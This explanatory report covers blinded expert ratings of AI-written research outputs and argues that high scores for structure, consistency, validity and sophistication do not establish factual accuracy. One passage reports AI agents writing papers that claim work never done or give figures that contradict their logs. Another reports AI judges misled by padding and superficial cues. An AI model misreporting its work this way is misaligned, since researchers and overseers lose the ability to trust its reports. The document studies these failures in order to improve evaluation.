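# Blinded expert ratings of AI research outputs, and why high ratings do not establish factual accuracy

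## What blinded rating of AI research involves

In blinded expert rating, people who know a field read texts without knowing who or what wrote them, and score the quality of each one against written criteria. Researchers now use this method to evaluate reports, research proposals, literature reviews, critiques and complete scientific papers produced by AI systems. This report calls these texts research outputs because they are offered as research. The scores let researchers compare one AI system with another, or AI systems with human specialists.

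A high score means that knowledgeable readers thought well of a text. Sometimes it is also a sign that the text is correct, but a reader can admire an argument without checking any of its facts, so a claim about accuracy needs separate evidence.

### From texts to scores

*AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues, 2026) is a small example of the whole procedure. The study tested whether AI systems can plan a physics research project as well as a specialist can.

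Specialists thought up eight projects without AI help, and for each one a graduate student or postdoc who works on the topic wrote a one-page plan. Three AI assistants (mid-2025 versions of ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek) each wrote a plan from the same title, background paragraph and goal. This produced 32 proposals, 8 human and 24 AI. Because all four plans for a project started from the same idea, a rater who liked the idea had no reason to favour one plan over another. Each AI plan came from a single attempt with a fixed prompt, and nobody polished it afterwards.

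Next, the researchers removed signs of authorship. Every proposal followed one template, with four headed sections and a method of at most five steps in under 300 words. Spelling mistakes can reveal a human author, so the researchers used ChatGPT to correct typos and grammar in the human plans while changing the content as little as possible. They then anonymised all 32 proposals and put them in the same visual format.

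The raters used a rubric, or written scoring guide, to score each plan from 1 to 5 on four aspects: clarity and structure, fit between methods and goal, resource planning, and feasibility. The scale was anchored, meaning that each point on it had its own description. For clarity and structure, a 5 meant a clear, logical sequence of steps in coherent phases, a 3 meant some structure with vague or loosely connected steps, and a 1 meant no discernible structure.

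Four people, all faculty members or senior postdocs, then scored every proposal, for a total of 512 scores, and guessed whether a human or an AI had written each one. All four were authors of the paper, which isn't ideal, though nobody told them how many proposals came from AI.

Liu and colleagues note that their four raters often disagreed, which makes the average score noisy. In *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026), three clinicians rated each answer to a set of diabetes-counselling questions, with some answers written by a chatbot and some by clinicians. The study measured their agreement with the intraclass correlation, the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between the texts and not from the raters or from noise. For a single clinician's score of overall quality, it was 0.154 on the chatbot's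 answers and 0.045 on the clinicians' answers, so a single score carried very little information about the answer. Averaging the three clinicians' scores raised the correlation only to 0.354 and 0.125.

The last step is to compare the ratings. In the physics study, the human plans averaged 3.52 out of 5 and the AI plans 3.51, with individual AI assistants ranging from 3.25 for ChatGPT to 3.74 for DeepSeek. Although the overall averages were nearly equal, the raters preferred the human plan in five of the eight projects. The AI plans made up the difference on the other three, especially a gravitational-wave project where the human plan scored only 2.4. Liu and colleagues report a correlation of −0.95 between the human plan's score and the AI plans' lead over it, though some of that is arithmetic, because the human score enters both numbers. Still, whether the AI plans are "as good as a human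 expert" depends a lot on how much effort eight experts put into one page each.

Liu and colleagues also had two newer AI systems rate the plans using the same rubric. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the AI plans an average of 4.47 and the human plans 3.59, while ChatGPT Pro 5.5 gave them 4.41 and 3.47. The study would have reported a clear win for AI if it had used only AI raters, which explains why people still do this kind of rating.

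### What researchers now rate

Experts now score other research outputs besides proposals. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) contains ratings of 951 critiques of positions in philosophy, politics and AI safety. In a blind study for *Deep-Reporter* (2026), three PhD-level experts scored 30 long AI-written reports, mainly to test whether an automated grader agreed with them.

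Some studies have reviewers compare outputs instead of rating them on a numerical scale. *CompareDR* (2026) covers reports that AI systems compile by searching for and combining sources. A human reviewer receives the original question and two anonymised reports, then picks the better one or declares a tie. The reviewer does this separately for overall quality and for each of five dimensions.

Raters have also judged peer reviews, one criticism at a time. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, had 45 scientists judge 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals.

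Complete scientific papers are harder to evaluate. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, asked nine AI agents to write follow-ups to 15 published or forthcoming papers. Scientists set the conditions a good follow-up must meet, but an automated judge applied them, so the study is related to blinded expert rating but not an example of it. It is still useful here because the judge had access to the code and logs behind each paper, which someone reading only the paper cannot see.

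### Why use ratings at all

Researchers use expert ratings mainly because many research questions have no answer key. A computer can mark a mathematics exam, but an exam measures how well an AI system recovers what people already know, as Liu and colleagues point out, and a research proposal is about something nobody knows yet. Lee and colleagues' follow-up papers have no answer key either, because there is no finished paper to compare them with. Researchers often can't wait for real-world results to show whether an idea was right. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* about the work people hope AI will do on the risks of AI, much of which lacks practical feedback from experiments.

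The other reason is that rating research takes less time and computing than doing it. In Baig, Joren and Benton's *TASTE*, a benchmark built on ratings of AI safety proposals, a researcher had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals, or six minutes each, though each project would take roughly four months to carry out. Finished work also takes substantial resources to repeat. The agents in Lee and colleagues' study ran for about 14 hours per paper on average, and six of the 15 problems needed a server with eight high-end graphics processors. Careful reading can take many hours too (Kim and colleagues' scientists spent 469 hours on their criticisms), but it usually requires far fewer resources than doing the research again.

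Blinded ratings can still be wrong. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that approval need not indicate correctness on research tasks where human judgement is systematically flawed. Ratings are reasonable to collect when better evidence is missing or too expensive, provided that one is careful about what they measure.

### Arguing well and being right

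A reader of an AI-written report may want to know whether it argues well and whether its claims are true. These two questions take different work to answer.

Argumentative quality is how well a text argues. The usual criteria can be grouped under four headings, though these are not a standard instrument. Structure is whether a reader can see what supports each claim. Consistency is whether the claims can all be true together. Validity is whether the conclusions follow from the premises, even if the premises are false. Sophistication is how far the text deals with objections, distinctions, uncertainty and competing explanations. An attentive reader can judge most of this from the text alone. *ReportLogic* (2026) treats the logical quality of AI-written reports as a separate subject. Its annotators work with a guiding question, good and bad examples, and hints about which passages to inspect.

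A text is factually accurate if its checkable claims are true and its sources support what it reports. To judge this, a person has to look things up outside the text or already know the answer.

The reviewers who are correct most often may not make the most significant criticisms. Kim and colleagues had scientists first judge whether each criticism was correct, then rate the significance of the correct ones. The human reviewer whom the scientists rated best on each paper was correct 92.3% of the time, compared with 81.9% to 86.2% for the three AI reviewers. But the AI reviewers' correct criticisms were rated more significant, averaging 1.53 to 1.61 on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 1.39 for the best human's.

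A combined score can hide a higher error rate. When Kim and colleagues counted only criticisms that were correct, highly significant and well supported, the AI reviewer built on GPT-5.2 beat the best human by 60.0% to 48.2%. But the AI reviewer was also wrong or unclear nearly twice as often, on about one criticism in seven, compared with one in thirteen for the human.

The gap looks wider for complete papers. Of the 135 papers in Lee and colleagues' study, 114 failed an integrity check, most often because the paper claimed work that the agent never did or gave numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence. Yet Lee and colleagues found that the agents readily produced papers that looked like proper follow-ups. A single failed item was enough to fail a paper, so the 114 papers were not necessarily fabricated throughout. The judge, GPT-6 Astra, also wrote 15 of the papers and passed the check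 more often than any other agent, so the ranking of agents is less trustworthy than the overall result. Still, a reader who has only the paper would have difficulty detecting mismatches between it and its logs.

### An invented report on school start times

The following example is invented, and it keeps the numbers small enough to follow.

A school board asks an AI system whether its high schools should start later. The system writes a report that recommends moving the first lesson from 7:30 to 8:30. The report argues that teenagers who start school later sleep longer, and it cites a study as finding that students at schools with a later start gained 0.3 points on a four-point grade scale. It argues that a gain of that size is worth the cost of rescheduling the buses. It also gives sensible answers to two objections, about sports practice and parents' working hours.

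Sixteen of the report's 20 checkable claims are right. Three have minor errors: one gives a publication year that is off by one, one gives the size of a survey as 1,420 students instead of 1,240, and one attributes a quotation to the wrong member of a research team.

The last claim is that grades rise by 0.3 points, but the cited study found a gain of only 0.03. This is a decisive claim, meaning a factual claim that would overturn the conclusion if it were false. A gain of 0.03 points doesn't justify the cost of the buses, so the case for the change fails. A simple count of correct claims, 16 out of 20 or 80%, would miss how serious this error is because it gives the wrong effect size the same weight as the wrong year.

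Suppose a rater scores the report without opening the cited study. The sections come in a sensible order, and the figure of 0.3 is the same in the summary, the body and the conclusion. The conclusion follows from the premises as written, and the report treats objections fairly. The rater gives high marks on all four headings, and the report deserves them, because the error isn't in the argument.

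A rater who has worked on school timetables might find 0.3 points suspiciously large for a change of one hour, but many raters won't have the knowledge to notice. Liu and colleagues' raters, for example, knew the broad field but were not necessarily experts on the topic of any given proposal, much like a typical grant panel. Even a suspicious rater couldn't tell from the report alone whether it was wrong or the study had found something surprising. To find out, the rater would have to open the study and compare one number, which might take five minutes.

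Suppose instead that somebody corrects the 0.3 to 0.03 and changes nothing else. The report is now more accurate, with 17 of its 20 claims right. But the same rater, who still hasn't opened the study, now sees a report that recommends spending a lot on buses for a tiny gain. The conclusion no longer follows, so the rater gives the report a lower score for validity.

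## Structure, consistency, validity and sophistication

In the school example, the rater lowered the validity score after somebody corrected one of the report's facts. That was right if validity means only that the conclusion follows from the premises, but wrong if it means that the report is trustworthy. Raters therefore need a precise definition of each quality before their scores mean much.

### One set of criteria among several

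No published study seems to score AI research on exactly these four qualities. They are one reasonable set among several, and researchers tend to choose criteria that suit the texts they are rating. Ten experts in *Towards a Medical AI Scientist* (2026) rated 20 papers, five by an AI system and 15 by people, on novelty, coherence, coverage, clarity and reproducibility. Coherence covered both logical flow and internal consistency, so a well-organised paper that contradicted itself had no obvious score. In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026), three reviewers gave each piece of AI-assisted social science a pass or fail on feasibility, on the consistency of its output, and on whether its method could credibly isolate cause and effect. *Reducing research bureaucracy in UK higher education* (2025) reports scores for rigour, significance and originality. None of these three lists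 includes factual accuracy as a separate criterion.

Two schemes are more detailed and come closer to the four qualities. *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language* (Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues, 2017) surveyed theories of argument from Aristotle onwards and sorted the qualities they describe into three groups. Logical quality is whether the premises are acceptable, relevant to the conclusion and sufficient to support it. Rhetorical quality is whether the text persuades its audience. Dialectical quality is whether it helps to settle a disagreement, for instance by answering objections. These three qualities, their sub-qualities and overall quality make up 15 dimensions. Three of the researchers then scored 320 posts from debate websites on each dimension, from 1 (low) to 3 (high). *Rhetoric, Logic, and Dialectic* (2020) later showed that large-scale annotation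 based on this kind of theory is feasible.

*ReportLogic* evaluates long AI-written reports and explicitly excludes factual correctness. Its eight criteria cover how a report is organised, how easy its explanation is to follow, and whether its conclusions have visible support. The 25 annotators all had at least a master's degree. For each of 1,572 pairs of reports on the same question, three annotators independently compared the reports on each criterion, rather than giving marks out of five, and the majority decided which was better.

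| Quality | Wachsmuth and colleagues | *ReportLogic* |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | Arrangement | Clear central claim; coherence of the whole and of neighbouring passages |
| Consistency | No separate score; part of whether premises are acceptable | Internal consistency |
| Validity | Relevance and sufficiency of the premises | Sufficient evidence; explicit links from evidence to conclusion |
| Sophistication | Answers to objections that the writer could anticipate | Qualifiers and counterpoints |

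The match is loose in places, and both schemes include things that the four qualities omit, such as emotional appeal. Most rubrics for student essays differ considerably. *Argumentative essay assessment with LLMs*, by Favero, Gaudeau and colleagues, reviewed 46 studies of automated essay scoring and sorted 82 scored traits by type. Most concerned rhetoric and language, and few concerned reasoning. Marking essays therefore gives teachers little preparation for scoring validity.

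### Structure

A text has good structure if its order lets a reader see which parts support which. The following passage, which would score high, comes from an invented report on whether releasing beavers upstream of a town would reduce flooding. The later examples come from the same report.

Beavers would probably reduce flooding in the town. In the next valley, flood peaks fell by 30% after beavers built dams. That valley has the same slope and soil as ours, and measurements on a dozen rivers show that valleys alike in slope and soil respond to dams in similar ways. A very large storm could still wash the dams away.

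This version would score low:

Beavers would probably reduce flooding in the town. Flood peaks in the next valley fell by 30% after beavers built dams there, and that valley has the same slope and soil as ours. Valleys alike in slope and soil respond to dams in similar ways. Measurements cover a dozen rivers. A very large storm could still wash the dams away.

Both versions make essentially the same claims, so they are about equally accurate, but readers of the second must work out which sentences are reasons and what they support.

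In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), the philosopher Stephen Toulmin proposed a way to lay out the parts of an argument. Hitchcock and Verheij (2006) explain in their introduction to *Arguing on the Toulmin Model* that he began with a person defending a claim against a challenger. Each question from the challenger brings out another part of the argument.

| Part | What it does | In the beaver report |
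|---|---|---|
| Claim | States what the writer wants the reader to accept | Beavers would reduce flooding in the town |
| Grounds (Toulmin's "data") | Give the facts behind the claim | Flood peaks fell by 30% in the next valley, which has the same slope and soil |
| Warrant | Explains why those facts support that claim | Valleys alike in slope and soil respond to dams in similar ways |
| Backing | Supports the warrant | Measurements on a dozen rivers |
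| Qualifier | Shows how strongly the writer holds the claim | "Probably" |
| Rebuttal | Names conditions in which the warrant would fail | A very large storm washes the dams away |

A rater can use this list to check whether anything is missing, although it takes practice. Hitchcock and Verheij report that James Klumpp, who teaches speech communication, finds that students have great difficulty telling the grounds from the warrant. *Toulmin's Warrants* (2002) argues that people who adopted the scheme have often distorted what Toulmin meant by a warrant.

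Texts with many transition phrases but no real connections between their points are hard to rate. One AI-written report in *ReportLogic* advises someone on whether to leave a job for a fully funded PhD at Princeton. It discusses the financial pressure and stress, then opens a new paragraph with a phrase about career development and lists the benefits. It never explains how much risk the benefits would justify, so the first paragraph has no effect on the second. A rater who looks for smooth transitions would score this report high, but the definition favours the low score that a rater who looks for support would give.

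A little evidence suggests that experts don't automatically reward signposts. In *Intrinsic Quality Assessment of Arguments*, Wachsmuth and Werner (2020) trained simple statistical models to predict the experts' scores for the debate posts. A model that used only features such as numbering and phrases like "on the one hand" predicted the scores for arrangement no better than guessing the average. But debate posts are short and may contain few such phrases, so I wouldn't assume the same holds for a 30-page report with headings.

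An expert can also find a text lacking even when every part is present. One scientist in Lee and colleagues' study complained that an AI-written paper did not tell a story. Lee and colleagues leave such judgements to expert review because their rubrics check only the necessary conditions that a scientist has set.

Even a perfect score for structure does not establish that flood peaks fell by 30%, or that the warrant is sound, since a reader can see exactly where the warrant is in an argument even when it is a bad one.

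### Consistency

The claims in a text are consistent if there is at least one possible situation in which all of them are true. This passage passes:

> The stream flooded four times between 2010 and 2019. Three of the floods came in winter and one in summer.

This one fails, though a reader has to count to notice:

> The stream flooded four times between 2010 and 2019. The winter floods of 2012, 2014 and 2016 were the deepest, but the summer floods of 2013 and 2018 did more damage to crops.

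The stream doesn't exist, so nothing in the first passage ever happened, but the passage is still internally consistent. A novelist can likewise keep a character's age, job and home town consistent for 400 pages, even though the character is invented.

Real inconsistencies can be hard to pin down. *ReportLogic* includes an AI-written report that divides China's households into nine strata. The report puts 1% of households in the second stratum, 10% in the third, 45% in the fourth and about 25% in the bottom four together. It puts 80 million households in the fifth, which is another 25% based on the report's statement that 3.2 million households are 1%. These shares add up to 106% without the top stratum. No two sentences contradict each other, so a rater has to add up the figures to find the problem. The strata could be read as overlapping, because the report describes the fifth as the lower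 half of 75% of all households. It isn't clear what that means, and a rater could reasonably call the passage unclear instead of inconsistent.

Annotators in *ReportLogic* agreed less on consistency than on any other criterion. The study measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With a rubric tailored to each pair of reports, kappa was 0.42 for consistency and between 0.68 and 0.78 for the other seven criteria. One likely reason is that contradictory claims can be many pages apart, so some readers miss contradictions that others notice. A perfect consistency score may therefore mean only that the rater found no contradiction.

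### Validity

Logicians call an argument valid if it is impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. Here is a valid argument with a false premise:

> All fish build dams. Salmon are fish. Therefore, salmon build dams.

If the first two sentences were true, the third would have to be true. The argument is therefore valid, but it isn't sound, because a sound argument must also have only true premises. Changing "salmon" to "beavers" throughout gives another valid argument, this time with two false premises and a true conclusion. So a reader can't tell from validity alone whether a conclusion is true.

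An argument can also be invalid even when every statement in it is true. "Some mammals build dams, and beavers are mammals, so beavers build dams" is invalid because the same reasoning would show that horses build dams.

Few research arguments are meant to be valid in the logician's sense. For example, flood peaks may fall in one valley but not in the next, however similar the two are. Arguments from one such case to another are inductive, meaning that true premises make the conclusion probable but don't guarantee it. Toulmin thought that most arguments outside mathematics and formal logic are like this, and that purely formal criteria can't assess them. A rater who applied the strict definition would have to fail nearly every empirical paper. In practice, raters judge how strongly the premises support the conclusion.

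This passage gives strong support:

> Flood peaks fell by 30% in the valley with beavers and stayed the same in three similar valleys without them. The beavers probably caused the fall.

This one doesn't:

> Flood peaks fell by 30% in the valley with beavers. Beavers would therefore end flooding across the country.

Probabilities make it easier to see what a score for support covers. Let C be the conclusion and G the grounds. The probability of the conclusion is

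P(C) = P(C given G) × P(G) + P(C given not G) × P(not G).

Suppose the conclusion has a 90% chance of being true if the grounds are true, and a 20% chance if they are false. If the grounds are as likely to be false as true, the conclusion has a probability of 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 55%. The rater's validity score concerns only the 90%. Somebody has to check the grounds to find out whether they are likely to be true.

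A writer can make any inductive argument strictly valid by adding a premise. The beaver report could add, "If flood peaks fell in the next valley, they will fall in ours." The conclusion now follows necessarily from the premises, but all the doubt has moved into the new premise. A rater who scores strict validity would have to reward this change, though it gives the reader no new reason to believe the conclusion. Toulmin's approach avoids the problem by treating the link between evidence and conclusion as a licence to draw the conclusion, which needs its own backing, rather than as another premise.

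When a report leaves out a step in its argument, a specialist may supply it without noticing, while an outsider sees a gap. For example, an AI-written market report in *ReportLogic* claims that growth in the biomedical industry has increased demand for devices that break open cells, but it doesn't explain which laboratory work is growing or why that work needs more of these devices. AI judges may also supply missing steps. When researchers deliberately damaged links in reports, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was relatively prone to overlook the damage, and *ReportLogic* suggests that it filled in the missing steps itself. A rubric should therefore tell raters whether to score the argument as written or the best argument they can reconstruct from it.

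### Sophistication

A sophisticated text deals well with objections, distinctions, uncertainty and competing explanations. Here is a passage that would score high:

Flood peaks also fell because those winters were dry. They fell 30% overall, but only 18% when we compare storms of equal rainfall, so the dams seem to explain more than half of the overall fall. The dams would help less in the largest storms, when the ponds are already full.

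And one that should score low:

> Complex hydrological dynamics may potentially modulate the observed attenuation. While outcomes could vary across contexts, further research may be needed to characterise these multifaceted interactions.

The second passage has plenty of technical words and caution but includes no rival explanation, so a reader can't learn from it what might be wrong with the 30% figure. Jargon is useful when it marks a distinction that ordinary words would blur, and hedging is useful when it shows which claim is uncertain and why, but the jargon and hedging in this passage don't do either.

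Length is harder to separate from sophistication, because answering an objection takes words. In Wachsmuth and Werner's analysis, a model given only the length of a debate post and its parts predicted the experts' overall quality scores with an average error of 0.36 points, compared with 0.45 for guessing the mean. The length-only model did slightly better than a model given every feature they tried. They call this a length bias, though they accept that quality may require some words.

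*JudgmentBench* (2026) had the same problem with pairs of AI outputs that differed in quality by design. The better output was also the longer one in 99.3% of comparisons, but people preferred it only 66.9% of the time, so they weren't just picking the longer text. The researchers then reversed the difference in length and asked annotators to judge the pairs again. This still could not isolate a bias towards length, because a longer text may contain more useful analysis and rewriting a text to a new length may change its quality.

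*ReportLogic* tested superficial cues more directly, but on AI judges. Researchers changed the surface of 300 reports without changing the argument. They padded some with repetition and added headings and numbering to others. In further versions, they labelled existing statements as "evidence", spelled out each "because" and "therefore", or added generic hedges. Padding misled the judges most consistently, headings and evidence labels sometimes misled them, and hedging had the weakest effect. These results are a reason to run the same test on experts, who may respond differently.

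A short report on a simple question is hard to rate. If a report explains that a reading is missing because the flood gauge broke in 2014, there may be no serious objection to discuss. A rater who expects counterarguments in every report would penalise this one for omitting them, even though they would be filler. It seems fairer to score a report against what its question requires, but the rater then has to know what that is.

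An outsider can score whether a text handles the objections it raises, but judging whether those were the objections that mattered requires knowledge of the field. Any attentive reader can see that the beaver report answers the objection about dry winters. A hydrologist might notice that it never mentions the reservoir that opened upstream in the same year, which could explain the whole decline. Toulmin held that standards of argument depend partly on the field, because the backing for a warrant might be a statute in one field and census statistics in another.

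This quality was rare in the debate posts. Wachsmuth and colleagues counted a post as sufficient in the dialectical sense if it adequately rebutted the counterarguments its writer could anticipate. Of the 304 posts that all three experts accepted as arguments, 231 got the lowest majority score and only one got the highest.

Even a perfect score doesn't show that the discussion is accurate, because an AI system could invent both the dry winters and the 18% figure it uses to answer the objection about them.

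### Where accuracy enters the scores

A validity score can reflect accuracy if raters consider whether the premises are acceptable. Many philosophers who study everyday arguments call an argument "cogent" when its premises are acceptable, relevant and sufficient. *On a Consequence in a Broad Sense* (Šuster, 2018) defends this standard and holds that an argument's logical quality, broadly understood, depends partly on how worthy of belief its premises are. On that view, a rater is right to lower the score for a doubtful premise.

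An acceptable premise can still be false. Wachsmuth and colleagues define a premise as acceptable if it is rationally worthy of belief, and explain that theorists use acceptability instead of truth because the truth is often unclear. The school board in the earlier example could rationally believe a false figure if it came with a respectable citation.

Definitions can shift between the two readings unnoticed. Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026), in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, first describe logical quality as whether the premises are relevant and sufficient, but then divide it into three parts, one of which is acceptability. The word "validity" also has other uses. For *Computational Phenomenology of Borderline Personality Disorder* (2025), blinded experts scored the validity of four analyses of qualitative data using eight criteria for assessing qualitative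 studies. Someone used to such ratings might take a validity score to cover much more than whether a conclusion follows from its premises.

Suppose the next valley in the beaver report has clay soil and the town's valley has sand, so the claim about matching soil is false. Three raters score validity from 1 to 5. Two of them don't know the area and give the report a 5. The third has worked there, finds the premise unacceptable and gives the report a 2. The average is 4, which a report with true premises and a slightly weak argument might also get. If another rater who doesn't know the area replaces the third and gives a 5, the average rises to 5, though the report hasn't changed. The score therefore reflects factual errors only when someone on the panel happens to recognise them.

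Experts may do little checking when they score acceptability. A model by Wachsmuth and Werner that used only the length of a post predicted the acceptability scores with an average error of 0.40 points, compared with 0.46 for guessing the mean. The improvement is small, and longer posts may have had better premises, but a score that can be partly predicted from length is still a poor substitute for looking up the facts.

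A rubric can reduce the confusion by telling raters to assume the premises are true when they score validity, and to record doubts about the facts separately. *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026), in which experts' ratings of overall quality were unreliable, similarly proposes scoring factual correctness separately from qualities such as methodological appropriateness. Raters may still find it hard to ignore an error once they have seen it, but they would at least have a separate place to record it.

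### Whether the four qualities are independent of accuracy

A report can score high on all four qualities and still be inaccurate. Changing "beavers" to "otters" throughout a true version of the beaver report would make most of it false, because otters don't build dams. But the parts would stay in the same order, the claims would still fit together, the premises, if granted, would support the conclusion just as well, and the report would handle the dry winters in the same way.

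Accurate texts can also score badly. A passage about beavers with its sentences shuffled would have poor structure even if every sentence were true, and a list of true facts can end in a conclusion they don't support.

The qualities have some logical connection with accuracy. True claims can't contradict each other, so a genuine contradiction proves that a text contains at least one false claim, though it doesn't show which one. A strictly valid argument with a false conclusion must have at least one false premise. Sophistication can make a text more accurate by weakening its claims. For example, "peaks fell by between 10% and 40%" is more likely to be true than "peaks fell by 30%".

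These connections make a low consistency score more informative about accuracy than a high one. A report has an error if the rater is right that it contradicts itself, but a report in which the rater finds no contradiction could still be inaccurate, like the otter version.

Someone might object that well-argued texts may contain fewer errors in practice, because people who reason carefully also tend to check their facts. McKeon (2024), in *On the Virtue-Theoretic Approach to Argument Appraisal*, discusses a criticism that the cogency of an argument is conceptually independent of the character of the person who makes it. Even if that criticism is correct, it doesn't answer the objection, because two things can be separate concepts and still be correlated, as height and weight are.

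The objection is plausible for human authors, who need time and care both to organise an argument and to check it. It is weaker for AI systems, which can produce a tidy argument without consulting any sources. Lee and colleagues' agents, for instance, wrote plausible follow-ups that mostly failed the integrity check. Also, if nearly all the reports in a study are well organised, their scores for structure will differ too little to separate the accurate reports from the inaccurate ones.

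The scores for the debate posts are consistent with the objection, but they do not show that well-argued posts were more accurate, because nobody in that study checked the premises against outside sources. Acceptability had a correlation of 0.53 with sufficiency and 0.46 with arrangement, so well-argued posts also tended to have premises that the experts accepted. The halo effect, in which a good impression of one quality raises a person's scores for the others, may have contributed to these correlations. Each of the three experts scored every quality of a post, and the study averaged the correlations found within each expert's scores. Finding out whether the well-argued posts were also more accurate would take a separate fact-check of the same texts.

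## How anchored scales are written and used

The four definitions describe what a rater should look for, but not how much of it earns a 3. If the scale labels only 1 as "poor" and 5 as "excellent", each rater has to decide that alone. One rater might give a 3 to an ordinary report with no serious faults, while another, after years of marking student essays, gives a 3 to a report that barely passes. The two may then score the same report differently even when they agree about its quality.

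Reviewers can use the same scale differently, a problem Wang and Shah (2018) call miscalibration in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*. For example, on a scale from 0 to 1, a lenient reviewer may give every paper at least 0.6 while a strict reviewer never goes above 0.4. Subtracting each reviewer's average from their scores would roughly fix that. But the difference between two reviewers can also vary along the scale, so that one reviewer's 0.2 is equivalent to the other's 0.1, while the first reviewer's 0.3 is equivalent to the other's 0.9. Statistical corrections often fail for this reason. Wang and Shah quote John Langford, who ran the programme of a machine-learning conference in 2012 and found that adjusting reviewers' scores did significant harm.

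Raters who score every quality the same can still disagree on the overall score, because they weigh the qualities differently. *What Can Natural Language Processing Do for Peer Review?* (2024) calls this "commensuration bias". Suppose a report gets 5 for structure and 2 for validity. A rater who weighs them equally gives it 3.5 overall, and one who counts validity three times as heavily gives it 2.75.

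It isn't clear how much disagreement a better scale would remove. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) analysed 134,991 reviews of grant applications in Norway, all scored from 1 (poor) to 7 (excellent). Stable differences between reviewers accounted for only 3.1% of the variation in disagreement. The study measured each score's distance from the application's average, ignoring direction, so mild but steady harshness may hardly show up in that figure. Still, Hesselberg and colleagues expect only small improvements from clearer criteria, and anchors are one way to make criteria clearer.

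### Four kinds of anchor

An anchor gives raters a shared meaning for a point on the scale. It can be a description of the text's features, a sample text, a reference group, or a percentile within such a group.

Liu and colleagues used described features as anchors for rating their physics proposals. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) does the same on its nine-point scale for grant proposals, which runs from 1 (exceptional) to 9 (poor). A 5 is a good, strong proposal with at least one moderate weakness, and a 7 has some strengths but at least one major weakness. Raters who disagree can point to the weakness they have in mind, but they may still disagree about what "moderate" means. A proposal can also fall between two descriptions, for instance if it is strong overall but has one major weakness.

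Sample texts can show raters qualities that are hard to describe. For *Cross-sectional analysis of the reliability and engagement metrics of YouTube videos*, two raters of videos about a weight-loss drug saw examples of low and high quality during their training. The poor examples typically lacked scientific references, relied on anecdotes or left out side effects. But if the sample for a score of 5 happens to be long and full of headings, raters may start rewarding length and headings rather than the quality the sample was meant to show. Samples also take work to prepare, since a full set for five points on four qualities requires 20 texts, and a sample about school timetables may not help someone rating a physics paper.

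A reference group ties a score to the work of certain people or to a class of publications. The Unjournal, which pays experts to evaluate research publicly but is not itself a journal, used such groups in an earlier scale from 0 to 100. According to its *Why these guidelines/metrics?*, a score of 75 to 89 meant work up to the standards of, say, the top 5% of committed researchers in the field, and 60 to 74 meant work that met the standards of well-respected professionals. The TASTE benchmark of AI safety proposals also uses reference groups. Experts already make such comparisons, so they can score quickly. However, raters know different people, and even a top researcher writes some weak papers. When the text is AI-written, a rater who asks "could a good professional have written this?" may also answer based on how polished the prose is.

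Details of wording matter in any anchored scale. The Unjournal's bands originally shared end points, with one from 40 to 60 and the next from 60 to 75, which confused some evaluators.

### Percentiles at The Unjournal

Around the end of 2023, The Unjournal switched to percentiles. Under its *Guidelines for evaluators*, a score of 70 means that the paper is better than 70% of "all serious research in the same area" that the evaluator has encountered in the last three years. "Serious" research is mainly the work of trained professionals who can spend months or years on a project. Evaluators decide what counts as the "same area" and should widen it for very niche topics. Those who suspect that they see better work than their colleagues do may compensate by lowering the standard of their reference group.

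Each evaluator gives seven percentile scores. The one closest to this report's four qualities is "logic and communication", which covers clear goals, explicit assumptions, correct steps and conclusions that fit the evidence. Because this score combines structure and validity, a badly organised paper with sound reasoning could get the same score as a well-organised paper with a gap in its argument.

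Evaluators also express how unsure they are by giving a midpoint, which they think the true value is equally likely to be above or below, and the smallest interval they believe has a 90% chance of containing the true value. An evaluator who knows the statistics but not the subject might put a paper's methods at 70, with an interval from 60 to 80, and its contribution to knowledge also at 70, but with an interval from 35 to 90. A reader should put much more weight on the methods score because its interval is narrower.

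Two further scores, from 0 to 5, cover the tier of journal where the paper should be published and the tier where it will be published. The Unjournal encourages fractional scores, so a paper with an 80% chance of a tier-2 journal and a 20% chance of tier 3 gets a prediction of 2.2. Anyone can later check that prediction against where the paper was published, but nobody can look up the paper's true percentile.

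Percentiles give a score of 50 an unusually precise meaning, but evaluators may not use it that way. *Unjournal data update* (Reinstein, 2025), a preliminary analysis produced with an AI coding assistant, covers 95 evaluations of 49 papers. In the seven research areas with enough ratings, the average overall score ranged from 61 to 79. Evaluators may be generous, or the papers may be good, since they are not a random sample of their reference group, as The Unjournal's *A first look at Unjournal's data* points out. Some of the scores may also date from the older scale.

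The intervals look somewhat too narrow. One evaluator's midpoint fell inside the other's 90% interval 64.5% of the time for the overall score and 53.1% of the time for logic and communication. If both evaluators made independent, normally distributed errors of the size their intervals imply, the figure would be about 75% rather than 90%, because both midpoints contain error. The shortfall from 75% may come from overconfidence, or from evaluators comparing the same paper with different bodies of research. A percentile also depends on when the evaluator gives it, since an unchanged paper will get a lower percentile as the work around it improves.

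### A dataset of rated critiques

The most detailed anchor descriptions in this report come from Cooper and colleagues' dataset of rated conceptual arguments. They wanted to improve AI reasoning on questions that have no known answer and no agreed method for finding one, such as whether people have free will. They assume that people can judge an argument more easily than they can settle the whole question, especially when they see what the argument responds to.

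The raters read a short text that defends a position, followed by a critique of it. A short position and critique took about 5 to 15 minutes to rate. The dataset has 1,458 ratings of 951 critiques on topics from voting rules to decision theory, and AI systems wrote 478 of the critiques. Six people gave ratings, but Emery Cooper gave 946 of them, so the dataset mostly reflects one person's judgement.

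The raters scored each critique from 0 to 1 on five main scales:

| Scale | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality | Attacks claims that don't matter to the position | Attacks claims whose falsity would weaken the position | Attacks claims that the position can't do without |
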